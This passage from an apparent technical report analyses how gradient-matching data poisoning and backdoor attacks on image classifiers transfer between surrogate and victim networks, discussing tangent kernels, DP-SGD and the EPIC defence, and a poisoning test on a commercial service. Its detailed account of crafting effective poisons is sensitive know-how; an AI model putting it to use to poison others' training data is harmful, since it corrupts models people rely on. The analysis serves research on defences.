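The limit depends on the architecture, which for Yang includes even the relative widths of the layers. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect similar kernels at the start of training in the gray-box setting, but not when the surrogate is a ResNet and the victim is a VGG, an older type of convolutional network without skip connections. The residuals can also differ, because wide, randomly initialized networks still give random outputs.

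Yang credits Jacot and colleagues with the earlier result that, in the infinite-width limit, the kernel of a fully connected network stays constant during gradient descent. If this held for real networks, a trained surrogate and a victim with the same architecture would have the same kernel at every training step, and their alignments could differ only because of their residuals. Yang's paper extends the result about initialisation to other architectures and leaves training to later work.

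There is some evidence that different architectures have similar infinite-width limits. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, computed infinite-width kernels of several fully connected and convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and planes. They split each kernel's predictions into components, ordered by how much weight the kernel gives them. They plotted the top five components for a photograph of a car and found them fairly consistent across seven kernels. The fourth seemed to capture the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges.

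This comparison was made by eye and covers only the largest components, so it is weak evidence about poisons. Tsilivis and Kempe also found that the top components tend to be robust, meaning that small pixel changes designed to mislead them often fail. Poison perturbations are also small pixel changes, so they plausibly act mostly through the smaller, less robust components. Those components looked random to human observers, and the plots comparing the seven architectures do not show them.

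### Measured kernels of finite networks

Measurements on real networks support the theory for some architectures. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) computed the tangent kernel for all pairs of 25 random CIFAR-10 images, before and after training. They did this at many widths for two fully connected networks, a simple convolutional network and a WideResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer).

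In the convolutional networks, the kernel changed a lot in size during training, and the relative change grew with width, but almost all of the change was rescaling, which does not affect poison-target alignment. Goldblum and colleagues therefore computed the correlation between the kernel's entries before and after training, which ignores scale. The correlation was high for wide convolutional networks and mostly rose with width for fully connected ones. For the WideResNet it fell with width, contrary to the theoretical prediction. Removing either batch normalisation or the skip connections left the correlation roughly constant across widths, so the fall appears to come from using the two together.

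These results compare a network with its own earlier state. Together with Yang's theorem, they suggest that two wide, simple convolutional networks of the same architecture still have similar kernels after training, because their kernels start out similar and then change mainly in scale. The argument fails for ResNets, which Geiping and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Two ResNets could still have similar kernels after training if the same data changed both in the same way, but the measurements do not test this.

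Tsilivis and Kempe measured how the kernel of a deep convolutional network changed during training on CIFAR-10, using a distance that also ignores scale. The kernel changed quickly at first and more slowly later, so a trained surrogate's kernel may be a poor guide to the victim's kernel in the early epochs. When they used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it, the kernel moved further from its starting point and then settled much earlier. A normally trained surrogate would probably be a worse stand-in for a victim trained this way, even if the two had the same architecture.

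None of these studies compares the kernels of two separately trained networks on a target and its poisons. Tools for this exist. Tang and colleagues use centred kernel alignment, which treats two kernels as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine between them:

$$\rho(K_1,K_2)=\frac{\langle K_1,K_2\rangle}{\|K_1\|\,\|K_2\|}$$

The similarity between two kernels ignores overall scale and can be computed for any two architectures, provided that both kernels use the same images in the same order. But a high similarity would be weak evidence that alignment transfers. With one target and 500 poisons, each kernel has 501 × 501 = 251,001 entries, and only 1,000 of them (0.4%) pair the target with a poison. Those entries determine the numerator of the poison-target alignment, but two kernels could differ completely in them and still have a similarity close to 1.

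### Input gradients and the transfer of other attacks

Geiping and colleagues claim that alignment often transfers between parameters and even architectures, citing Charpiat and colleagues and *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018). The second paper compares different models directly, but through their input gradients. Its main derivation concerns evasion attacks meant to raise a trained model's loss.

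Let $g_s$ and $g_v$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to the input's pixels, on the surrogate and the victim. Suppose the attacker may change the input by a total Euclidean distance ε, which differs from the per-pixel bound used elsewhere. The best change according to the surrogate is a step of length ε along $g_s$. If the victim's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_v\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\langle g_s,g_v\rangle}{\|g_s\|}\;=\;\varepsilon\,\|g_v\|\cos(g_s,g_v)$$

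An attacker with full access to the victim would step along $g_v$ and raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|g_v\|$. The cosine, the input-gradient alignment in equation 18 of the paper, is therefore the fraction of this increase that a transferred attack achieves.

The other factor, $\|g_v\|$, is the victim's sensitivity, which does not depend on the surrogate. In an invented example, the loss of a victim with a gradient of length 10 and an alignment of 0.3 rises by 3ε, while that of a victim with length 2 and alignment 0.9 rises by only 1.8ε. Demontis and colleagues therefore treat alignment as a relative measure. In their experiments, models with stronger regularisation, which keeps a model simpler and smoother, had smaller input gradients and were damaged less by both evasion and poisoning. They warn that gradient sizes are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm. For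 example, the logistic classifier with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable model.

The evasion experiments used handwritten eights and nines from MNIST, a standard digit dataset, and Android apps from the malware dataset DREBIN. The models were support vector machines (SVMs), logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, each in a simpler and a more complex version. For the digits, the surrogate and victim were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. Higher input-gradient alignment between the two models had a statistically significant correlation with more similar perturbations, and also with a higher ratio of the error from the transferred attack to the error from a direct attack on the victim.

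For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues replaced the loss on the altered input with the loss on clean validation data after training. The gradient is still taken with respect to the features of the poisoning example, but it now includes that example's effect on the trained weights. They ran tests on digits and photographs of faces, with training sets of 500 and 300 examples and up to 20% poisons. On both, alignment again correlated with the similarity of the perturbations and with the ratio of errors. The best surrogates were usually about as strongly regularised as the victim, because this improved the alignment. Some transferred poisons did more damage than poisons made directly on the victim, which the linear approximation rules out. Demontis and colleagues' explanation is that smoother surrogates lead the attacker to better solutions.

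The attacks in these poisoning experiments were untargeted, whereas gradient matching aims at one target. Neural networks appeared only as victims, because efficient untargeted poisoning attacks on them were still an open problem. The correlations require a direct attack on the victim for comparison, so they are probably based on the SVMs and the logistic and ridge classifiers. Neural networks were quite resistant to poisons made on simple linear surrogates. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that the result they cite is about evasion and suggest only that alignment "appears to be a useful metric" for poisoning as well.

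A more basic difficulty is that two networks can have perfect input-gradient alignment but different poison-target alignment. For example, network A might compute $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and network B might compute $v\,(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the inputs. If all weights equal 1, both networks output $x_1+x_2$, so their input gradients are the same for every input and their input-gradient alignment is 1. If the target is (1, 0) and the poison is (0, 1), both with the attacker's label, the parameter gradients of network A's output at these points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with cosine 0. In network B, the extra weight $v$ makes them (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with cosine 0.5. The loss gradients have the same cosines because the residuals have the same sign. A small training step on the poison therefore moves the target's output toward the attacker's label in network B but leaves it unchanged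 in network A.

The reasoning of Demontis and colleagues applies to gradient matching if one replaces the loss with the poison-target alignment. Let $A_s$ and $A_v$ be this alignment on the surrogate and on the victim, as functions of the poisons' pixels. The attacker chooses the pixel changes $\Delta$ to raise $A_s$. For small changes, the victim's alignment rises by about $\langle\Delta,\nabla_x A_v\rangle$, so the share of the possible gain that transfers depends on how well the pixel gradients $\nabla_x A_s$ and $\nabla_x A_v$ agree. The cosine between them is defined for any pair of architectures, because both gradients are taken with respect to the same pixels. Neither Demontis and colleagues nor Geiping and colleagues report this cosine, and a single measurement would not be enough, because $A_v$ changes whenever the victim's weights do.

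## How alignment changes during the victim's training

Two studies tracked alignment across the epochs of a victim's training. Geiping and colleagues measured batch alignment under their own attack, and *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) measured poison-target alignment under a related backdoor attack. Both studies used CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim. Their results therefore show how alignment changes with new random weights and over a full training run, but not with a different architecture.

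### Batch alignment with and without poisons

Geiping and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on clean data and another on poisoned data. For each mini-batch, they computed the cosine between the batch's gradient and the adversarial gradient, and averaged these cosines over each epoch. Early in training the average was positive for both networks, so the early alignment does not depend on the poisons. The average stayed positive until the end in the poisoned network but turned negative in the clean one, which means that ordinary training then pushed the target away from the adversarial label.

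Geiping and colleagues do not explain why a clean network starts with a positive alignment. The residuals suggest a reason. A new network treats all images much alike and gives them roughly the same probabilities, p. Suppose it gives 40% to "truck" and splits the rest evenly among the other nine classes. Lowering the score for trucks then reduces the loss on most training images, and also on the target under almost any adversarial label. If the tangent kernel is the same for every pair of images and treats all classes alike, the inner product of the adversarial gradient with the gradient of a class-balanced batch is proportional to

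$$\|p\|^2-p_{\text{adv}}$$

where $p_{\text{adv}}$ is the probability of the adversarial label. In this example it is 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13 for every adversarial label except "truck". Clean images of the target's own class only start to work against the attacker once the network can tell the classes apart.

An attack can fail even when the average alignment is positive. Geiping and colleagues note that the target usually loses its correct label before it receives the adversarial one, so the attack has to keep working after the network has begun to misclassify the target.

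They also remark that the sign of the alignment is crucial and its size less important, since many batches contain one poison or none. This is right for a very small step, but the size also affects how far the adversarial loss falls over a whole training run.

The average cosine can be positive even when the adversarial loss rises, because batches with longer gradients move the weights further. Suppose three batches have gradients of length 1 and a cosine of 0.02, and a fourth has length 3 and a cosine of −0.03. The average cosine is +0.0075, but if the adversarial gradient stays the same, the four inner products add up to a negative number and the adversarial loss rises. The average can also understate the poisons' effect if batches with poisons have longer gradients than the rest.

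The learning rate, or step size α, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epochs 14, 24 and 35 of 40. Geiping and colleagues mark these drops on their plots and enlarge the period after the first one, but do not discuss whether the alignment changes there. A drop shortens the next step but leaves the gradients at the current weights unchanged, so it cannot directly change the cosine. It makes the step-size condition for lowering the adversarial loss ten times easier to meet, so a weak alignment is more likely to be enough. Any change in the alignment would have to result from the smaller steps, for instance because the network now fits its training data more closely.

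Geiping and colleagues also plot the step-size bound from their Proposition 1 for both networks. The printed bound is incorrect, and they do not specify whether they used it for the plot, so the plot adds little to the cosine curves.

### The poisons' own gradient in Sleeper Agent

Souri and colleagues adapted gradient matching to backdoors. At test time, the attacker adds a small coloured patch to any image from a chosen source class so that the victim gives it the attacker's label. The training images never contain the patch. The poisons are images from the attacker's class with each pixel value changed by at most 16, and the adversarial gradient is averaged over many patched source images with the attacker's label. Crafting then works as it does for a single target.

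Souri and colleagues added two techniques. With example selection, the attacker perturbs the images with the largest gradient norms on the clean surrogate instead of choosing at random. With surrogate retraining, the attacker pauses at four evenly spaced points in the 250 crafting steps, retrains the surrogate on the data with the current poisons included, and continues crafting at the new weights.

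They then plotted the cosine with the adversarial gradient over training in three settings, all with a 1% budget:

| Victim's training data | Gradient compared with the adversarial gradient | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean images of the attacker's class | Almost zero |
| Basic poisons | Poisons | 33.95% |
| Poisons made with selection and retraining | Poisons | 85.27% |

The poisons from the strongest attack had by far the best alignment. This is the most direct evidence that better-aligned poisons succeed more often, but it comes from comparing three settings that differ in several ways.

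The plot shows selection and retraining only in combination, so their separate effects on alignment cannot be read from the curves. Used alone, retraining raised attack success to 59.42% and selection raised it to 63.49%. Selection also favours images with large gradients. If these gradients stay large on the victim, the poisons influence each training step more at the same cosine similarity, so part of the gain in success could come from gradient size rather than better alignment.

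The attack's success can also change the alignment. As the victim learns to give patched images the attacker's label, the residuals of those images shrink, and the images it does not yet label this way dominate the adversarial gradient. In the later epochs, a difference between the curves may therefore partly result from the attack's success rather than cause it.

Souri and colleagues plot alignment without the clean data in each batch, while Geiping and colleagues include it. Neither measure can be calculated from the other, and neither study plots both for the same victims.

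### Why alignment drifts

Poison-target alignment depends on the residuals of the target and the poisons, and on the tangent kernel between them. The residuals and the kernel both change as the victim trains.

Residuals shrink as the network fits its training examples, but the network fits some images sooner than others. This can change the alignment, which would stay the same if all the poisons' residuals shrank by the same factor. Suppose two poisons have gradients of length 1, with cosines of 0.6 and 0.2 to the adversarial gradient, and the components perpendicular to the adversarial gradient are also perpendicular to each other. The sum of the two gradients then has a cosine of 0.53 with the adversarial gradient. If the victim fits the better-aligned poison first, and that poison's gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length while both gradients keep their directions, the cosine of the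 sum drops to 0.26.

Batch alignment also depends on how quickly the network fits the clean data. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) compared poisoned and clean gradients on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small grey clothing images. The poisons were 100 images labelled "dress" with photographs of coats blended into them. Their gradients were longer than the clean ones, and the gap was proportionally larger in a network that had already learned the clean data, because its clean gradients had become small. This could help explain why the poisons can keep batch alignment positive late in training.

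This advantage may not last throughout training. When Hong and colleagues also added a white square to 1% of the images and labelled those images "coat", the poisons' gradients were again much longer at first, but the difference shrank over 20 epochs as the network learned the square as a new feature. Neither kind of poison was limited by an epsilon bound, so gradient-matching poisons may behave differently.

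The tangent kernel changes as the network's features change. Tsilivis and Kempe measured a larger change under adversarial training than under normal training. This should make a normally trained surrogate less useful against an adversarially trained victim, which is consistent with the results of Souri and colleagues. Their attack's success fell from 85.27% to 52.83% when the victim used adversarial training. But adversarial training also makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes, which could weaken the poisons regardless of how the kernel changes.

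When a developer retrains only the last layer, the features stay fixed, so that layer's kernel does too. Yang and colleagues found that around 90% of poisons contributed to an attack's success in this setting, compared with about 8% when the victim trained from scratch. They attribute the difference to the last layer's gradient being easier to match, because it has far fewer dimensions. The fixed kernel would also help, since the poisons still act on the features the attacker made them for.

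Drift does not weaken every poison. When the victim was trained from scratch, Yang and colleagues found that the effective poisons' gradients became more similar to the target's gradient, and very different from one another, before the network mislabelled the target. The ineffective poisons' gradients resembled one another and formed larger clusters. An average over all the poisons can therefore hide a small group whose alignment is rising. Yang and colleagues recorded these similarities with their own defence switched on, so the values may differ somewhat in an undefended victim.

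Longer training does not undo the attack either. Using the same 100 poisoned datasets, with a 1% budget and ε = 8, Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 25% after 40 epochs and 45% after 200. If alignment drifted steadily towards zero or below, one would expect the extra epochs of clean data to remove the poisons' effect.

### What the surrogate has learned

The surrogate in the basic attack has seen only clean data, while the victim learns from the poisons as it goes. Souri and colleagues argue that poisons can overfit to a clean surrogate for this reason, and they introduced retraining to close the gap. With selection switched on, success on CIFAR-10 rose with the number of retraining rounds:

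| Retraining rounds | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63.49% |
| 2 | 70.66% |
| 4 | 85.27% |
| 8 | 86.48% |

On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05%, two rounds doubled the success rate from 22% to 44%.

Retraining also gives the surrogate new weights, so the poisons have to work at several successive points in weight space. This variety alone could account for part of the gain. Poisons made on an ensemble of four clean surrogates, without retraining, succeeded 74.81% of the time, compared with 85.27% for one surrogate with four rounds of retraining. This suggests that exposure to the poisons also matters, but the standard errors are four to six percentage points. Retraining the surrogate just as often on clean data would be a better control, but Souri and colleagues do not report that experiment.

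Differences in the clean data seem to matter less. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues trained the surrogate on a random part of the dataset and the victim on another random part of the poisoned dataset. The attack succeeded in four of five runs when each had half of the data, and in three of five when each had 30%. With so few runs, these results show only that the attack can work despite such a mismatch. Removing data at random also leaves the poisoned share of the victim's data about the same.

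How long the surrogate has trained can make a difference too. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of epochs of training before crafting, with a 1% budget on CIFAR-10. With ε = 16, a surrogate trained for only 20 epochs could be good enough. With ε = 8, success kept improving as the surrogate trained for longer. (The paper's text prints ε = 8 for both cases, but the one it describes as easier must be 16.)

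A longer-trained surrogate probably has features closer to those of a victim near the end of training. When pixel changes are small, the attacker has less room to compensate for a mismatch, which would explain why extra training helps most at ε = 8. But the experiment measured attack success, not alignment, and a well-trained surrogate might provide more useful gradients for crafting. The result is still evidence against the idea that the victim's first few epochs decide the outcome. If they did, a surrogate from early in training should work well even at ε = 8.

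### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Curves of alignment and attack success can only show that the two are correlated. To test whether alignment causes success, an experimenter could remove only the component of each batch gradient along the adversarial gradient and see whether the attack still works. This requires knowing the target, which an experimenter does but a defender does not. The interventions researchers have tried are defences, and they change more than the alignment.

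One of them is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a training method designed to limit what a network reveals about any single training example. It shortens every example's gradient $g_i$ to a length of at most C, adds the results up over a batch of n examples, and then adds random noise ξ:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\xi\right)$$

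The noise has standard deviation σC in every weight, where C is the clipping norm and σ is the noise multiplier. Hong and colleagues proposed using this method against poisoning without requiring a useful privacy guarantee. They call the general approach gradient shaping because it aims to reduce the differences in length and direction between poisoned and clean gradients.

Clipping each example's gradient to a maximum length C preserves that gradient's direction, but it changes the direction of the sum when some gradients are longer than C and others are not, because only the long ones shrink. If the poisons have the longest gradients in a batch, clipping reduces their influence relative to the clean data. In the experiments of Geiping and colleagues, the victim instead clips the gradient of the whole batch. This multiplies the batch gradient by a single number, so it leaves batch alignment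 unchanged and acts like a smaller learning rate.

Noise lowers the cosine in a different way, by making the batch gradient longer. On average it has no component along the adversarial gradient, so the expected inner product stays the same. If a batch gradient of length 1 has a cosine of 0.01 with the adversarial gradient, adding noise of length 10 lowers the cosine to about 0.001. In a network with 11 million weights, however, the noise typically contributes only about 0.003 along the adversarial direction, compared with 0.01 from the batch itself, so the alignment keeps the same sign in almost every step.

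The damage comes from the length of the noisy step. In the descent lemma, the curvature term grows with the squared length of the gradient, here by a factor of about 100, so a step that would have lowered the adversarial loss may now raise it. The same applies to the ordinary training loss, so noise strong enough to stop the poisons this way should also make it hard to learn from clean images. The experiments confirm this.

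### What happened to attacks under DP-SGD

For their targeted attack, Hong and colleagues used feature collision against victims that had already trained on clean data and then trained further with poisons. Clipping often worked against a single poison. For a logistic classifier on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, a clipping norm of 0.1 cut the attack's success from 46.58% to 9.33%, and the classifier lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the same norm cut success from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting with noise gave about the same success rate with a 15% loss of accuracy.

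With several poisons, clipping alone no longer stopped the attack. On the shopping records, the success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping norm, but the average number of poisons needed for a successful attack rose from 1.08 to 5.43 as the norm fell from 8 to 0.1. The attacker could make up for shorter gradients by adding more poisons, as expected if clipping reduces each poison's influence but leaves its direction largely intact. Adding noise lowered the success rate to 7.14%, but the classifier then lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

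Hong and colleagues also measured gradients during a single-poison attack that succeeded under normal training and failed under DP-SGD. The poison's gradient was on average 7.46 times as long as a clean one under normal training, but only 1.14 times as long under DP-SGD. The cosine between poisoned and clean gradients fluctuated much less under DP-SGD, but it does not involve the adversarial gradient, so it cannot show whether the poison's gradient still pointed in the direction the attacker wanted. The change in length is the clearer result, and it concerns how strongly the poison influenced training.

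Other groups tested DP-SGD on attacks that use gradient matching, with ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10 and a 1% budget:

| Source of the test | Attack | Success without and with DP-SGD | Accuracy without and with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 40 epochs | Gradient matching, ε = 8 | 25%, 2% | 92.48%, 70.34% |
| Yang and colleagues, 200 epochs | Gradient matching, ε = 8 | 45%, 2% | 94.95%, 80.71% |
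| Souri and colleagues | Sleeper Agent, ε = 16 | 85.27%, 13.14% | 92.31%, 70.00% |

Geiping and colleagues found a similar trade-off between attack success and accuracy. When they held the clipping norm at 1 and increased only the noise, validation accuracy fell by over 20% before attack success dropped below 15%. A network that reaches only 70% on CIFAR-10 has learned noticeably different features from a surrogate that reaches 92%. The attack may therefore fail because the victim's kernel no longer resembles the surrogate's, or because the victim has not learned enough for the poisons to act on, so the drop in success cannot be attributed to alignment alone.

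Geiping and colleagues also describe a simple way to counter the defence, which they consider a good baseline. An attacker who knows the noise level can clip the poisons' gradient and add fresh noise to it at every crafting step. If the surrogate's gradients can be made to resemble those of a noisy victim, at least part of the protection comes from the mismatch between the two networks.

### Removing isolated examples

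Yang and colleagues tried to remove the effective poisons altogether. Their defence, called EPIC, uses the observation that the gradients of these poisons drift away from their own class and from each other. After a warm-up period it repeats the following steps every few epochs:

1. Within each class, choose a set of central examples, called medoids, so that every example in the class has a gradient close to that of some medoid. The set contains 10%, 20% or 30% of the data, depending on the setting.
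2. Assign every example to its nearest medoid.
3. Drop each medoid that has no example assigned to it except itself.

Comparing full parameter gradients for 50,000 images would take too much computation, so EPIC uses the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer. Its "gradient space" is therefore a proxy for the space of full parameter gradients, where the attacker does the matching.

Yang and colleagues report that EPIC cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1% with ε = 8 and 200 epochs of training, while accuracy fell from 94.95% to 90.26%. In a separate comparison, EPIC's mildest setting left a success rate of 2.3% and an accuracy of 92.50%. EPIC also reduced Sleeper Agent's success rate from 78.54% to 11.55%. Dropping the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence worked much worse, removing more clean images and leaving many effective poisons in place.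 Gradient isolation can therefore help identify poisons that are hard to detect from their loss.

Removing a poison eliminates both its alignment and its influence, so the result confirms that the attack depends on certain examples but does not establish which property of their gradients matters. Removal also takes out clean images, which changes the clean part of the batch gradient.

The timing of the removal is more informative. EPIC's warm-up lasts 10 epochs at the mildest setting and 30 at the strictest. In the 40-epoch runs, the strictest setting left all the poisons in the data for three quarters of the training but still lowered attack success from 25% to 1%. The learning rate in these runs started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 25 and 35, so 98% of the learning rate summed over all epochs came before the first removal.

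The poisons evidently had to keep acting until near the end of training. Good alignment early on, when the steps are longest, was not enough, because the clean data later reversed the poisons' effect even with comparatively tiny steps. This fits the curves of Geiping and colleagues, in which batch alignment without poisons is negative after the early phase, so training raises the adversarial loss. The strictest setting also lowered accuracy from 92.48% to 87.03%, so the loss of clean images may have contributed to the effect.

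The accuracy lost to EPIC depends heavily on how much clean data the victim has. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, tested EPIC on transfer learning with 50 images per class and a poison budget of 14%, using only attacks that had succeeded against an undefended victim. EPIC stopped all of the gradient-matching attacks, but even at its mildest setting accuracy fell from 89.45% to between 70% and 73%. In Yang and colleagues' transfer-learning tests, which used the full CIFAR-10 training set, EPIC did not reduce accuracy. With 50 images per class, many clean images probably have no close neighbour in gradient space either, so EPIC discards them along with the poisons.

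## How often the poisons work on other architectures

The curves of alignment during training all come from ResNet-18 victims. For victims whose architecture differs from the surrogate's, the evidence is mostly success rates.

### Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues ran the test with the most trials, using gradient matching on the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues. The benchmark fixes 100 cases, a budget of 1% and ε = 8. The victims were a ResNet-18, a MobileNet-V2 (a small network designed for phones) and a VGG11. In some runs the attacker lowered the matching loss on several surrogates together.

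| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two each of ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Four older attacks on the same benchmark never exceeded a 4% success rate on any of these architectures. With 100 trials, the standard error is about five percentage points for success rates near 45% and just under three for rates near 8%. The gap between ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and VGG11 almost certainly is not.

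Even 8% is higher than expected without poisons. In Souri and colleagues' experiments, a clean VGG11 mislabels about 11% of CIFAR-10 test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a clean network would give the target the attacker's label about 1.2% of the time.

Using four ResNet-18s instead of one did not raise success on VGG11, so overfitting to one set of ResNet weights does not explain why the poisons failed. The mixed surrogates raised success to 35% at the same budget and bound, which shows that VGG11 is vulnerable to the attack and that ResNet-18 is a poor surrogate for it. It is less certain how much of the gain comes from the two VGG11s in the mixed set, because the set also contains two MobileNets.

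Adding MobileNets to the surrogates barely changed how often the poisons worked on MobileNet-V2 victims (37% against 38%), so ResNet-18 seems to be a good enough surrogate for them. Geiping and colleagues call the two architectures similar. Both have skip connections, which VGG11 lacks, but other results make it doubtful that this explains why the poisons transfer differently to VGG11.

### Backdoors on CIFAR-10

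The following results are for Sleeper Agent, the backdoor attack of Souri and colleagues, with a budget of 1% and ε = 16. Success is the share of patched images that the network gives the attacker's label. Only the attacks in the first two rows retrain the surrogate while making the poisons.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network of the victim's architecture | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% |
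| One ResNet-18 | – | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| Two MobileNet-V2s and two ResNet-34s | 70.30% | – | 46.48% |
| Four networks of the other two architectures | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six networks, including the victim's architecture | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

The first row has standard errors of five to six percentage points. Souri and colleagues give neither error bars nor the number of trials for the other rows, so small differences mean little.

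In the backdoor attack, poisons made on one ResNet-18 were less than half as successful on MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 as poisons made on the victim's own architecture. The two architectures were about equally vulnerable, whereas the targeted attack succeeded less than a quarter as often on VGG11 as on MobileNet-V2. The backdoor attack allows pixel changes twice as large, selects which images to poison, and retrains the surrogate. Any of these differences could affect transfer, so we cannot assume that a fixed distance between ResNet-18 and VGG11 determines it.

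The fourth row shows that a variety of surrogates can help even if none of them has the victim's architecture. Four surrogates, a mix of ResNet-18s and MobileNet-V2s, produced poisons that succeeded 55% of the time on VGG11, compared with 32% for a single ResNet-18. Only the single surrogate was retrained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using several surrogates. Still, the result makes it more plausible that the MobileNets contributed to the jump from 7% to 35% in the targeted attack.

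ResNet-18 seems to be an easy victim. Poisons made with four surrogates, none of them a ResNet, reached 63.11% against it, about the same as those made with one ResNet-18 surrogate without retraining (63.49%). Including the victim's architecture, which also raised the number of surrogates from four to six, added only 5 points for ResNet-18, compared with 25 for MobileNet-V2 and 30 for VGG11.

### Transfer in one direction and the other

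Souri and colleagues also tried a VGG11 surrogate against a ResNet-18 victim, to simulate an attacker whose network is weaker than the victim's. The attack succeeded 57.47% of the time, compared with 31.96% for a ResNet-18 surrogate against a VGG11 victim. They do not say how many VGG11s they used or whether they retrained them, so part of the gap may come from a difference in the attack.

A symmetric measure of similarity, such as centred kernel alignment, gives the same value whichever network comes first, so it cannot explain the gap alone. If the gap is real, the surrogate's quality or the victim's susceptibility must also contribute.

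For a rough estimate of how large these effects could be, suppose the success rate is the sum of the surrogate's quality, the victim's susceptibility, and how well the two match. Suppose also that the match is the same in both directions and equally good for the two same-architecture pairs. The four success rates for ResNet-18 and VGG11 then imply that ResNet-18 is about 18 points more susceptible as a victim and that VGG11 is about 8 points better as a surrogate. This model can fit any four numbers, so the fit is not evidence for it. The fit shows only that a symmetric match is compatible with very different success rates.

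The difference in susceptibility may come from the learning rate rather than the architecture itself. Geiping et al. and Souri et al. both trained ResNets with an initial learning rate of 0.1, but MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 with 0.01. Neither group tested the architectures at the same learning rate.

The epsilon bound could also make transfer asymmetric. The linear approximation of Demontis and colleagues limits the Euclidean distance, so the share of the possible gain that transfers is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients, which is the same in both directions. But under a per-pixel bound, the best small change moves every pixel by the full ε, in a direction that depends only on the sign of that pixel's gradient.

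If the gradient of the poison-target alignment with respect to two pixels is (3, 1) on network A and (1, −1) on network B, the cosine between the two gradients is about 0.45.

| Surrogate | Best pixel change | Gain on the other network | Largest possible gain there |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (+ε, −ε) | 2ε | 4ε |
| A | (+ε, +ε) | 0 | 2ε |

Poisons made on B achieve half of the possible gain on A, while those made on A achieve none on B. A depends mainly on the first pixel, so the wrong sign on the second removes only half of the gain there, but B depends equally on both, so the same error removes all of it. Nobody appears to have measured whether ResNet-18 and VGG11 differ in this way.

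### ImageNet and a commercial service

On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues made poisons with several common architectures, one at a time, and tested them on the others, with a budget of 0.1% and ε = 16. The attacker knew nothing about the victim. They found that poisons can transfer between architectures in this setting too. But each pair had only ten runs, which gives a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so the results are too noisy to rank the pairs reliably.

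Geiping and colleagues also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the classifier's architecture. Huang and colleagues had already misled it on CIFAR-10 with MetaPoison. The ImageNet test used the otter and the Labradors, with a ResNet-18 surrogate, a budget of 0.1% and a bound of ε = 32, which is about 13% of the pixel range and four times the bound in the original otter example. Because the service accepted at most a million images, Geiping and colleagues uploaded up to 950 per class. They had it train five models, which all reached about 69% accuracy.

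All five models ranked "Labrador retriever" among the five most probable labels for the otter, but only one ranked it first, so by the usual definition the attack succeeded once in five attempts. A 95% confidence interval for that success rate is from under 1% to about 72%, and it covers only the randomness of training, because all five models had the same target and poisons. Geiping and colleagues do not report how an unpoisoned AutoML model ranked "Labrador retriever" for this photograph, so it is hard to tell how much the poisons raised its rank. The test dates from 2020 and shows that an attacker could sometimes succeed without knowing the victim's architecture or training code, but it does not show how often that would work on a commercial service today.

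### Vision transformers and newer training recipes

The victims in these experiments were convolutional networks trained with random flips and crops. In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) used gradient matching on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and on ResNets with more recent training recipes. To let a dataset's owner detect whether someone had trained on it, the owner picks secret images called keys, gives each a random label, and perturbs training images of that label to match the key's gradient. A network that later gives the keys their secret labels far more often than chance has probably learned from the marked data. In this report's terms, the keys are the targets and the suspected network is the victim.

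The experiments used ImageNet with ε = 16 and usually four victims per setting. Ten keys shared a total budget of 0.1%, so each had at most about 130 poisons, a tenth of the budget in the otter example. An extra term in the objective made the changes less visible, which may also have weakened them.

Most of the keys were random noise, but Bouaziz and colleagues also tried ordinary test images, which are more like the targets of a poisoning attack. In the results below, the surrogate and victim are both DeiT-small, a vision transformer with about 21 million parameters. "Simple" augmentation resizes, flips and crops images. "Strong" augmentation adds colour changes, blur and blends of several images. Each cell gives the share of keys whose secret label was the network's top prediction, then the share whose secret label was among its top ten.

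| Surrogate's augmentation | Victim's augmentation | Test images as keys | Noise as keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | 15.0%, 60.0% | 57.5%, 100% |
| Strong | Strong | 0%, 27.5% | 10.0%, 87.5% |
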